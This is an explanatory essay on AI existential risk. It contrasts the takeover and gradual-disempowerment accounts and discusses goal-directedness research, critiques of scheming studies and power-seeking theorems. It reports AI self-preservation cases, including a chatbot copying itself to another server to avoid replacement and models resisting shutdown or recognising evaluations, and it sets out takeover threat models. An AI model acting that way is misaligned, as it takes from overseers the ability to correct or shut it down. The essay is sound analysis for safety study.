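# Is AI risk a matter of machines seeking control or of people gradually losing influence?

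## The two accounts of AI risk and what divides them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some researchers consider it one of the gravest dangers of the century, and others dismiss it as science fiction. Those who take it seriously disagree about what the disaster would look like.

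In the takeover account, the main danger is that AI systems pursue their own goals and take control from humans. In the erosion account, people, firms and governments hand more and more work and decisions to AI until humans no longer steer their own society. This could happen without any AI system seeking power. Defenders of a third position, the proxy reading, argue that people who talk about fearing machines with desires are really worried about companies, incentives and concentrated control, or should worry about those instead.

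### Two stories

Both accounts concern AI agents, which are systems that are given a task and then choose and carry out a series of steps towards it, such as writing software, searching the web or placing orders, with little human direction. A chatbot that answers one question is hardly an agent, but the same model becomes one when a company connects it to the company's e-mail and bank account and tells it to cut costs.

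The best-known story for the takeover account comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Kasirzadeh (2024) retells it in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Someone gives a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human at almost everything, the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Humans might switch the system off, which would mean fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to stop them. Human bodies also contain matter that could become paperclips. The system therefore gets rid of the humans, without malice or any wish to rule. Staying in operation and gaining resources would help with nearly any goal, a thesis Bostrom calls instrumental convergence.

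In less exaggerated versions of the paperclip story, an AI agent whose goals differ from those of its developers behaves well for as long as they can correct it, and acts against them once it can win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a plain version of this account, in which systems whose goals do not match human interests may prefer a world they fully control, and may disempower the humans who stand in the way.

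*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) supports the erosion account, starting with the example of a cup of coffee. Shops reliably sell coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because customers have wages to spend. Nobody in the chain has to care about the person who drinks it. Now suppose, along the lines of the paper's argument, that AI systems become cheaper and better than people at every job in the chain. A roaster that keeps its human buyers and accountants loses business to one that does not. As wages shrink, customers have less say over what the economy produces. A government once funded by taxes on people's work is now funded by taxes on AI profits, so it has less reason to listen to voters. Each step makes sense to whoever takes it, and no machine rebels. People may end up comfortable or unable to afford bread, but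 either way they have little means of changing course.

Both accounts rely on the concept of alignment, the degree to which a system does what humans want. Misalignment is the gap between what the system does and what humans want. The paperclip system is misaligned because its makers wanted a useful number of paperclips without anyone being killed. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to social systems, so they count an economy as aligned to the degree that it produces what people want, whether or not it is fair or good.

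If takeover is the danger, AI systems that reliably did what people wanted would remove most of it. In the erosion account, however, every AI system can faithfully follow its owner's instructions while the economy as a whole drifts away from what people want. "What humans want" also depends on which humans are meant. An agent that serves the roaster's owner perfectly may serve the roaster's former staff badly, and by a demanding enough standard it could fairly be called misaligned from the start. Applying that standard does not make the problem easier, because a developer who can make an agent obey its owner does not necessarily know how to make it serve everyone.

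### When a loss counts as existential

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced the standard definition of an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". If that outcome happens, it is an existential catastrophe.

Extinction alone is not an adequate definition of existential catastrophe. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will eventually run down. Extinction as late as physics allows would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions, so the real concern is premature extinction. Extinction is also only one of four classes of existential risk in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Another, "flawed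 realization", covers futures in which humanity reaches a very high level of technology in a form that is dismal and beyond repair. The erosion account depends on a category like this because humans survive, and even prosper, in many of its scenarios.

One dispute is whether a catastrophe must happen quickly. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, understands a catastrophe as a single decisive event, the moment at which humanity failed. Read strictly, this definition excludes a slow loss of influence. There seems little reason to make speed part of the definition, since a loss that takes forty years is just as permanent as a sudden one. A defender of Ord could reply that even a slow process has a last moment when people could still turn back, though perhaps nobody notices it at the time.

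Permanence is a harder test for the erosion account to pass. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires that people lose the practical ability to shape the goals that matter, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, with no realistic means of getting that ability back. Neither dependence on AI nor a temporary delegation or interruption of control is enough. A country whose hospitals cannot function without AI is dependent, but on this test its position becomes existential only as part of a wider loss that people can no longer undo. Much of what alarms people about reliance on AI today would fall well short of that.

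The definition also leaves open what counts as "humanity". Bostrom uses the word to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, whatever its species. On that usage, whether a future in which AI systems run everything is a catastrophe depends on what happens to the things worth valuing. Kasirzadeh, like most writers on AI risk, uses "humanity" to mean human beings.

### From Butler to gradual disempowerment

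The fear of machines gaining supremacy over people is older than the computer. The English writer Samuel Butler predicted it in an 1863 letter to a newspaper in New Zealand, where he then lived. The letter is now in his *Canterbury Pieces*. In Butler's account, people make machines more powerful and self-regulating every day, and more and more people spend their lives tending them. The machines have no ambition, jealousy or greed, and they do not fight for supremacy. Butler proposed destroying every machine at once, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant any of this.

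*The Machines—Concluded*, a chapter of Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), consists largely of an imaginary treatise that takes the idea further. The treatise's author argues that society cannot simply give up steam power, because a larger population now depends on it and would fall into anarchy without it. The author also describes people who would accept life as the machines' domestic animals in return for cheaper food and clothing. They expect the change to be too gradual for any "clashing of desires" between humans and machines to lead to a fight. The author is horrified by them and wants three hundred years of inventions destroyed. The treatise's description of people gradually becoming dependent on machines is recognisably the erosion account.

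The mathematician Alan Turing cited the novel *Erewhon* when he wrote about the subject in 1951. He thought it probable that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and expected them at some stage to "take control". The phrase could mean that they would seize control or merely end up with it. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, classifies the passage as rapid machine takeover, which fits Turing's remark about pace better than it fits the novel. In 1959 the statistician I. J. Good explained how machines could improve quickly. A machine good enough at design could design a better machine, which could then design one better still. He called this an intelligence explosion in 1965.

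In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the founder of cybernetics, warned that people might be able in principle to understand and stop a machine, yet realize too late that they should have. Checkers programs could already beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of play and training. The owner of a bottle factory run for maximum output, he wrote, could go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener advised people to be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. Later writers separated two parts of his worry. The mistaken purpose became central to the takeover account, while human supervision that is too slow to be effective is part of the case for erosion.

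Bostrom organised these scattered warnings in a 2002 paper that sorts existential disasters by how they unfold. The sudden ones, or "bangs", include a badly programmed superintelligence that wipes out humanity. The gradual "whimpers" include a long process of evolutionary competition that erodes what people value. Another class includes a small group controlling the first superintelligence and imposing its values on everyone else. The paper thus covers all three dangers that people now set against one another, although the evolutionary scenario concerns a civilisation more advanced than any human one and is at best a forerunner of the erosion account. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then developed the takeover case at length. According to Kulveit and colleagues, abrupt takeover and deliberate misuse have motivated most research on existential risk from AI since then.

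Stories of gradual failure returned around 2019, when the AI researcher Paul Christiano published an essay describing both a gradual failure and a violent one. Kasirzadeh later distinguished "decisive" risks from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock brings it down, and Kulveit and colleagues introduced the name "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises such scenarios, treats them as a new class. They are new compared with the literature that followed *Superintelligence*, but Butler had told a similar story long before.

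### What "better framed" can mean

The erosion account is a literal forecast of gradual change, not a metaphor for sudden takeover, and it could turn out false. Kulveit and colleagues note that payments for labour have made up around 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and they describe a future in which that share tends towards zero. The forecast would be wrong if AI came to do most kinds of work and the share held steady, or if the share collapsed and ordinary people still governed themselves as well as before.

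A takeover could also be slow. AI agents with goals of their own could gather money and influence over decades, and the result would still be a takeover because they had sought it. The two accounts differ on whether AI systems' pursuit of their own ends drives the loss of human influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the product of many agents instead of one. The proxy reading, that talk of a machine takeover is really about corporate power, concerns the other division, between literal and figurative speech. Someone can accept that reading and also expect human influence to literally wear away.

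The claim that AI risk is "better framed" in one way or the other combines three separate questions: which course of events is more likely, what certain words mean, and which description helps people act well.

Judging which course of events is more likely requires forecasting. Relevant evidence includes how AI agents behave when their instructions conflict with their goals, and what happens to wages and elections as firms and governments adopt AI.

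People who agreed on every expected event could still disagree about what it means for an AI system to "want" something or for humanity to be "in control". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes losing control of AI systems from losing the ability to influence the world in desired ways, and argues that enough disruption would make humans lose control even if no AI gained it. The erosion account makes sense under this usage, but it will seem confused to a reader who thinks control can be lost only when someone else takes it.

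Whether a description of AI risk helps people act well depends on how they react to it, which is a separate question from whether it correctly predicts what AI systems will do. Talk of rebellious machines might persuade a legislature to fund tests of AI agents, or voters might dismiss it as science fiction. Talk of slow dependence might draw attention to tax and labour law, or it might lead people to think that nothing is urgent.

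The answers may therefore differ from one question to the next. A person could consistently believe that takeover is the less likely course, that the word "want" fits AI agents only loosely, and that laws work best when they place duties on companies. An argument on one question also doesn't settle another. For example, AI systems without desires in the human sense may still act to prevent anyone from switching them off, and stories about all-powerful machines may be true even if companies profit from them.

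## What it means to say that an AI wants something

In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, told an audience in London about a chatbot that had copied itself to another server after researchers said they would replace it. Hinton concluded that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) disputes this, because the transcripts show that a person had given the chatbot the goal it was protecting. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about the word "want", which people use in at least four senses.

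### Four senses and four cases

In the most familiar sense, a want is a felt desire, such as thirst or longing. A want can also be an internal state that represents an outcome and drives action towards it, whether or not the system feels anything. Some writers mean only that the system has a stable tendency to bring about the same outcome, even when circumstances change and obstacles appear. Saying that a system "wants" something can also be a convenient way to predict its behaviour, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance.

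*Digital Dogs in Hats*, an essay on AI and intentionality, summarises the three stances Dennett set out in 1987. People predict a falling stone from physical laws, which is the physical stance. They predict an alarm clock by asking what its makers designed it to do, which is the design stance. They predict a human opponent at cards by treating the opponent as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, which is the intentional stance. Dennett holds that people are justified in attributing goals to anything, living or not, when doing so helps to predict what it will do.

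The four senses come apart when applied to particular systems.

| | Felt desire | Internal state representing the outcome | Stable disposition | Useful for prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Barely: a set point | Yes, within narrow limits | Yes, but so is knowing its design |
| Chess program | No | Yes | Only on the board | Yes |
| Profit-maximising firm | Only in its people | Yes, in plans and accounts | Usually | Yes |
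| Language-model agent on a long task | Unknown | Partly, on early evidence | Varies with model and instructions | Often |

*The Road to Wanting*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), discusses the simplest kind of thermostat. A strip of two metals bends as the temperature changes, switching on the heater below 70°F and the air conditioning above 74°F. This keeps the house between those temperatures in varied weather. But if the thermometer sticks at 67°F, the heater keeps running, because the device doesn't predict consequences, search for alternatives or learn.

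IBM's Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through possible moves for ones that led to a win. It had no passion for chess, and *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* points out that people can be sure of this because its engineers understood all of its code. It also pursued victory only by choosing moves, and would have done nothing if someone had taken the pieces away.

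A firm pursues profit across a much wider range of circumstances. It replaces a manager who quits and finds a new supplier when the old one fails, and its budgets and sales targets represent the profit it is after. We can say that the firm wants profit without supposing that it feels anything beyond what its owners and staff feel.

Language-model agents are the disputed case. According to *What does it mean to have a mind?*, an essay on the vocabulary of AI psychology, Anthropic's researchers found that their model Claude began "representing" stress when it discovered that it had limited resources for a task. They did not conclude from this that Claude is conscious. A model might represent stress without feeling it.

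### A causal test for agents

The thermostat and the firm both produce a steady result, yet most people would call only the firm an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference by defining an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A firm would charge more if it learned that its customers had become less sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly blocks the water well, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe, so it is not an agent.

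In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, which is 0.70. Choosing left gives 0.30, so a mouse that is trying to get the cheese chooses right.

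Suppose an experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, and runs enough trials for the mouse to find out. The two figures swap, and a mouse that is seeking cheese starts going left. The experimenter could change the ice instead. If the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four and the cheese is usually on the right, it does best by aiming left. A clockwork mouse that always went right would have collected just as much cheese at the start, but it would go right in every version of the experiment. The adaptation shows that the mouse makes a decision and that the cheese is its objective. The mouse needs a chance to learn of the change, so moving the cheese once without its knowledge would not test whether it adapts.

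The definition has awkward results for some machines. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep operating it as before, and is therefore not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a program for good results. The training process would produce a different program in a different environment, but the finished program no longer learns and generally won't adapt.

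A language-model agent is harder to classify. Its trained parameters don't change while it works either, but it can revise its plan in response to error messages and new instructions, so it could pass the test within a single task.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Goal-directedness also comes in degrees. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's idea as how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a particular outcome than by guessing at random.

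Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. An observer who guesses at random gives each move a probability of 0.5, which has a natural logarithm of about −0.69. A second observer assumes that the mouse values getting the cheese at +1 and missing it at −1, and chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected value), where β is the mouse's competence. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β rises it picks the better move more reliably. With the best-fitting β, the second observer predicts that the mouse will reach the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The average logarithm of this observer's predictions is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. The mouse's score is the difference between the two observers' averages, 0.19. A mouse that never missed would score 0.69, the maximum for a single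 choice between two options.

Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 on this measure, because its failure is not accidental. Tasks with more choices allow higher scores, since they give more opportunity to see evidence of a goal. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) takes a related approach. It defines goal-directedness as how likely the behaviour is under a more goal-directed way of generating it, divided by how likely it is under a less goal-directed one.

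A language model that fails at a task may lack the ability or may not be using it. To separate these cases, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. The score is the model's actual improvement over random performance, divided by the improvement over random performance it could achieve by fully using its capabilities.

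Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, picking from several that are each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Towers built from randomly chosen blocks average 15 centimetres. If the model could average 17 by using all its skill but averages 16, it scores (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5. Because the score compares the model's result with what that model is capable of, a less skilled model can still score 1 by using all the skill it has.

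Everitt and colleagues first tested the parts of the job separately to estimate what each model could do. One part was estimating a block's height from noisy measurements, which the model could repeat to improve its estimate. They then gave whole tasks to eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor tower.

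Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models kept roughly the same ranking from task to task, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model itself. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved the towers it built, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed.

These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents. The study also measured only how hard a model works at a goal in its prompt. As Everitt and colleagues point out, training may have given the models other aims, such as keeping their answers short, which would compete with careful measuring. The takeover account warns about goals that nobody put in the prompt, and a model could have a strong goal of that kind even if it put little effort into stacking blocks.

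Behaviour alone also cannot tell us what is going on inside a model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. When there was no door and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. The model mostly adapted to whether the key was useful, as an agent should on Kenton and colleagues' definition, but the key sometimes distracted it.

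Arghal and colleagues then used probes, which are small programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a coarse map of where the agent and the goal were, as well as plans several steps long, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with both. This is modest evidence of wanting as an internal state, since the model represents where it is supposed to go. It does not prove that the representation causes the moves, because a model can contain information it does not use.

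### Shah's objection

Some people argue that AI is risky because any sufficiently intelligent system must be goal-directed. They point out that inconsistent preferences lead to avoidable losses. For example, an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with, having lost three pennies. Theorems in decision theory show that an agent whose choices satisfy certain rules of consistency behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, which means picking the action with the best average result according to some scoring of outcomes. They conclude that a very capable AI would avoid such losses, and so would maximise expected utility and pursue its goals relentlessly.

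Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher and a co-author of the block-stacking study, objected in 2018 that the last step does not follow. Even a robot whose motors twitch at random maximises some utility function. Someone can write one that awards a point whenever the robot does what it in fact does at that moment, given everything that has happened so far, and no points for anything else. The same method works for any behaviour. So we cannot tell whether an AI has goals in the ordinary sense, let alone dangerous ones, just from knowing that it maximises some utility function.

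*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that this is technically sound but argues that Shah misses an important connection between consistency and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker claim that these arguments show a pressure towards goal-directedness. This pressure is easy to imagine in a system that already cares somewhat about results, since inconsistent habits lose it some of those results and it does better without those habits. Other critics of Shah point out that developers grade AI systems in training on what they achieve, so a system that ran in circles would get poor grades even though it perfectly maximised a utility function for running in circles.

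Shah can accept the point about training, and thinks people are likely to build goal-directed agents. Shah objects only to basing that prediction on a theorem about rational choice instead of on facts about how people build AI. This objection seems right, and it also makes the question easier to investigate, because researchers can test whether training on results produces systems with goals.

The measures described earlier largely avoid the problem, because the researcher must specify which outcomes the system might be pursuing. A robot that chooses its twitches uniformly at random scores zero on MacDermott and colleagues' measure for every outcome. It also fails Kenton and colleagues' test, because it would choose its twitches the same way whatever effects they had.

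### Wanting in the behavioural sense

When Yudkowsky and Soares write that advanced AI will want things, they mean that it will behave as though it wants them. According to *Resources for Chapter 3*, from the supplement to their book, such an AI will reliably steer the world towards certain outcomes, anticipate obstacles and adapt to changing circumstances, whether or not it has feelings. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, an essay that uses the word in the same way, gives the example of a blender. Nobody would say that a blender "wants" to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might well start talking as though it had goals, without knowing anything about its insides.

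Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to behave as though it wants things because, as *Will AIs have human-like emotions?* puts it, such behaviour helps with winning. In *The Road to Wanting* they compare a driver who has memorised the turns between two places with one who has learned the street map. Only the second can readily plan a route between two new points. They think evolution kept producing animals that behave as though they want things because pursuing an outcome flexibly overcomes more obstacles than following a fixed routine. Training AI on hard, varied tasks would favour the same flexibility.

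The chess program shows a weakness in this argument, because it plans superbly but does nothing to avoid being unplugged. A language model might also be very good at planning how to achieve whatever its user asks for, and just as good the next day at planning the opposite, with no lasting preference for either. Skill at planning for a goal is not the same as having the goal. A defender of Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a system carrying out a long project in the real world, unlike a chess program, must deal with obstacles that nobody listed in advance, some of which will be people. That is a good reason to expect the system to persist within a project, but a much weaker reason to expect it to keep the same goal from one project to the next.

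In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to the book, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow objects to any talk of computers wanting things. Fortnow argues that a computer only follows instructions, and that people should not mistake complexity for desire. On this view, an AI that seems to pursue a goal does so because of its training, which is not evidence of independent agency. Fortnow worries more about malicious use and misplaced trust. The argument is a good objection to the idea of a machine with feelings or a will of its own. But it does not show that an AI lacks a disposition to pursue a goal, because a disposition can come from training and still be real. A guided missile is dangerous to its target even though it follows the target only because engineers built it to.

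### Lessons from ape-language research

People can also see wants where there are none. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Washoe, a chimpanzee whom Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised almost as their child, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Many researchers thought a breakthrough was close. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. In one 16-sign "sentence", Nim repeatedly asked for an orange.

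Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, find similar faults in many studies of scheming. The studies rely on striking anecdotes and often lack control conditions or a clear account of what would count as scheming. They also tend to describe their results in stronger terms than the evidence supports. In one study, models could tell transcripts of safety tests from transcripts of ordinary use, and the researchers concluded that models often "know" when they are being evaluated. Summerfield and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, an image classifier that can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones would know whether its own computer was indoors.

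A menacing cover story can have the same effect. A model told both to finish a set of problems and to shut itself down may waver between the two, and a researcher may report that it tried to avoid shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better may waver in the same way, but nobody would be alarmed.

Summerfield and colleagues also compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without having a gangster's desires. The comparison is a sensible warning against treating a character's motives as the model's own. It is less reassuring about harm, because an AI agent that plays an embezzler while connected to a company's real accounts could move real money. It is most useful for casting doubt on the idea that a model has one settled goal behind all the parts it plays. Summerfield and colleagues do not dismiss the possibility of such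 a goal, or the existential risk that might follow from it, and they want stricter experiments because they take that risk seriously.

### Which senses the takeover account needs

The takeover account does not require an AI system to feel desire. If a system reliably gathered resources and defeated every attempt to correct it, people would lose control whether or not it felt anything. Proof that machines have no feelings would matter greatly for how people should treat them, but it would not change the risk of takeover.

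If saying that a system wants something means only that this description helps predict its behaviour, then thermostats want things too. That sense is too weak to support the account in which machines seek control. The account requires a stable disposition to steer towards an outcome that people did not intend, over a long period, and to treat human interference as another obstacle. An agent that drops its goal whenever a user types a new instruction lacks this disposition, although a person could still use the agent to do great harm. Instrumental convergence is a claim about what systems with goals have reason to do, so it cannot by itself establish that a given system has the disposition.

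Internal states also matter in the version of the account where an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to win. Before that point, its record would look like that of a system that does what people want, and an observer who judged by the record alone would attribute the wrong goal to it. Arghal and colleagues give this as one reason to look inside models as well as at their behaviour. Using probes, they found inside GPT-OSS-20B an approximate location for a goal square that they had chosen themselves.

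## The argument that AI systems with goals would seek control

The takeover account needs AI systems that steer persistently towards outcomes people did not intend. Its central argument is that such systems would have reason to take control from people, more or less whatever their goals were. The argument has five premises:

1. People build highly capable AI systems that pursue goals.
2. Some of these systems have goals that differ from what people want.
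3. Power helps with most goals, so these systems seek power.
4. Some of them succeed in taking control from humanity as a whole.
5. Humanity cannot regain control, and losing it is an existential catastrophe.

Critics of the conclusion have to reject at least one premise, and they often start from a more detailed version of the argument in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to build AI systems that plan towards goals, because many useful jobs seem to require such planning. Most of the dispute is about the later steps in the argument.

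### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. If so, intelligence would not guarantee, as people sometimes hope, that a machine sees what is good and acts on it. Carlsmith gives the example of a chess program built to lose. Making the program more intelligent makes it better at losing, but it does not start trying to win, or to relieve poverty, even after it learns what people mean by "good".

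The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It means we can't assume that a system will have decent goals just because it is intelligent. But the intelligent systems people actually build might still tend to have decent goals, so the thesis alone is not a reason for alarm.

The alarm comes from how developers train AI. They mostly cannot write a goal directly into a system. Instead, they select for behaviour that scores well, and several different goals can produce the same behaviour. Carlsmith describes a system that learns to leave mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. Its goal may be to reach exits or to reach green arrows, and developers can't tell which from its behaviour until it is in a maze where the arrow is somewhere else.

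### Why power helps with most goals

The paperclip system had a reason to stop people from switching it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point with the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off.

Stephen Omohundro described several such reasons in 2008, and Bostrom developed them into the instrumental convergence thesis. Besides staying in operation and gaining resources, Bostrom lists becoming more intelligent, improving technology and keeping the same goal, since a system is less likely to achieve its current goal if someone gives it a different one.

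Simple systems have already learned to control resources that nobody rewarded them for controlling. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated environment. The hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. Neither team was rewarded for touching the blocks and ramps in the environment, but the hiders learned to barricade their room with blocks, and later to lock a ramp inside before the seekers could use it. Because the trainers were not trying to discourage this behaviour, the experiment shows how the incentive works but not whether it would persist if they trained the agents to resist it.

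Some misaligned systems would not seek power. Carlsmith imagines an AI system in charge of an electricity grid that, during certain storms, supplies only town A, although its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. People in town B may suffer badly, but the system isn't trying to acquire more computers or keep the engineers out. Short-term goals also weaken the incentive to seek power, since power often takes time to acquire and its benefits come late. An agent that cares only about the next ten minutes has little reason to begin a five-year effort to control a company. Carlsmith therefore treats instrumental convergence as an empirical prediction about how strategic planners with flawed goals will generally behave, and accepts that it could be false.

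### The objection that machines have no drive to dominate

The AI pioneer Yann LeCun thinks this fear confuses intelligence with a drive to dominate. In a 2019 article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador traced that drive in humans to evolution. Machines did not evolve as we did, so on this view they have no reason to share the drive, however intelligent they become. The psychologist Steven Pinker has similarly denied that intelligent agents "must turn into ruthless conquistadors".

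LeCun is probably right that intelligence alone brings no drive to dominate, but the argument doesn't need one, and the coffee robot has none. The argument is that power is useful, and that a system that plans well enough to notice this would seek it. As Carlsmith points out, nobody has to infer that AI will seek power from the fact that humans do.

A stronger version of the objection is that evolution often rewarded the pursuit of power, whereas developers can train against it. If that training works well, an AI system might have flawed goals and still never consider seizing power. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously but suspects that it would be hard to achieve. A system that understands the world in general would also understand how power would serve its goals, and it would have to consistently leave that knowledge out of its plans.

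### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify this disagreement with mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They consider an agent that moves between a fixed set of situations, called states. A goal assigns a number, called a reward, to each state, and an optimal agent collects as much reward as it can over time.

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one permanent end state, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. Only the end state matters to it in the long run. If the values of the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so staying on is best in three cases out of four. If staying on leads to n end states, it is best in n/(n+1) of cases, which is 90 per cent for nine end states and 99 per cent for ninety-nine.

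A similar result holds even if the values are not independent. The starting point can be any goal, such as one that values shutdown at 10 and the other end states at 6, 3 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four states. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, so staying on is best in the other 18, which is again three-quarters.

Turner and colleagues prove the general result by swapping values in this way. If a goal makes shutdown best, swapping shutdown's value with that of another end state produces a goal that makes staying on best. Among all the reshufflings of a goal, those that favour shutdown therefore can't outnumber those that favour staying on. The same reasoning applies to any choice where one option leads to a copy of everything the other offers, and more. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who dies reaches a single "game over" state, while a player who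 survives can reach thousands of others. Most ways of assigning rewards in Pac-Man therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring.

Turner and colleagues also define how much power a state gives an agent. It is the average, over possible goals, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (V*(s) − R(s))

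V*(s) is the total reward an optimal agent collects from state s onwards, with later rewards counting for less the closer γ, a number between 0 and 1, is to 0. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent gets whatever it does next. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has a power of 0.5. An agent that can still choose among three end states gets the best of three draws, which averages 0.75.

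An optimal agent does not always seek power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. With rewards drawn as before, the action that leads to less power is best for two-thirds of goals.

### The assumption behind the count

The figure of three in four depends on treating every assignment of values as equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reshuffled goals may be more likely than others in practice, and that developers usually try to specify good ones. If training succeeds nine times out of ten in making an agent value shutdown above every other outcome, then staying on is best at most one time in ten, however many end states are added. The theorem remains true because most possible goals still favour staying on, but the developer has made those goals improbable.

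Turner and colleagues reply that it may be hard to specify a goal that doesn't reward harmful kinds of power-seeking. They may be right, but that is a claim about training that the theorem does not establish. The theorem also applies only to optimal agents that can fully observe a finite set of states, while trained systems are rarely optimal. In the example above, staying on is one of the available moves, and no human is trying to reach the switch. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They accept that nobody yet formally understands when seeking power in their sense leads an agent to disempower anyone, and they do not claim to have proved that superintelligent AI will seek power.

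The philosopher David Thorstad has developed these criticisms furthest. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) raises five challenges to theorems of this kind, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) develops three against Turner and colleagues. One of the three is that the theorem concerns the wrong premise. Resistance to shutdown would explain why people couldn't easily stop an AI system already pursuing a goal that would disempower humanity, but it doesn't show that the system would pursue such a goal.

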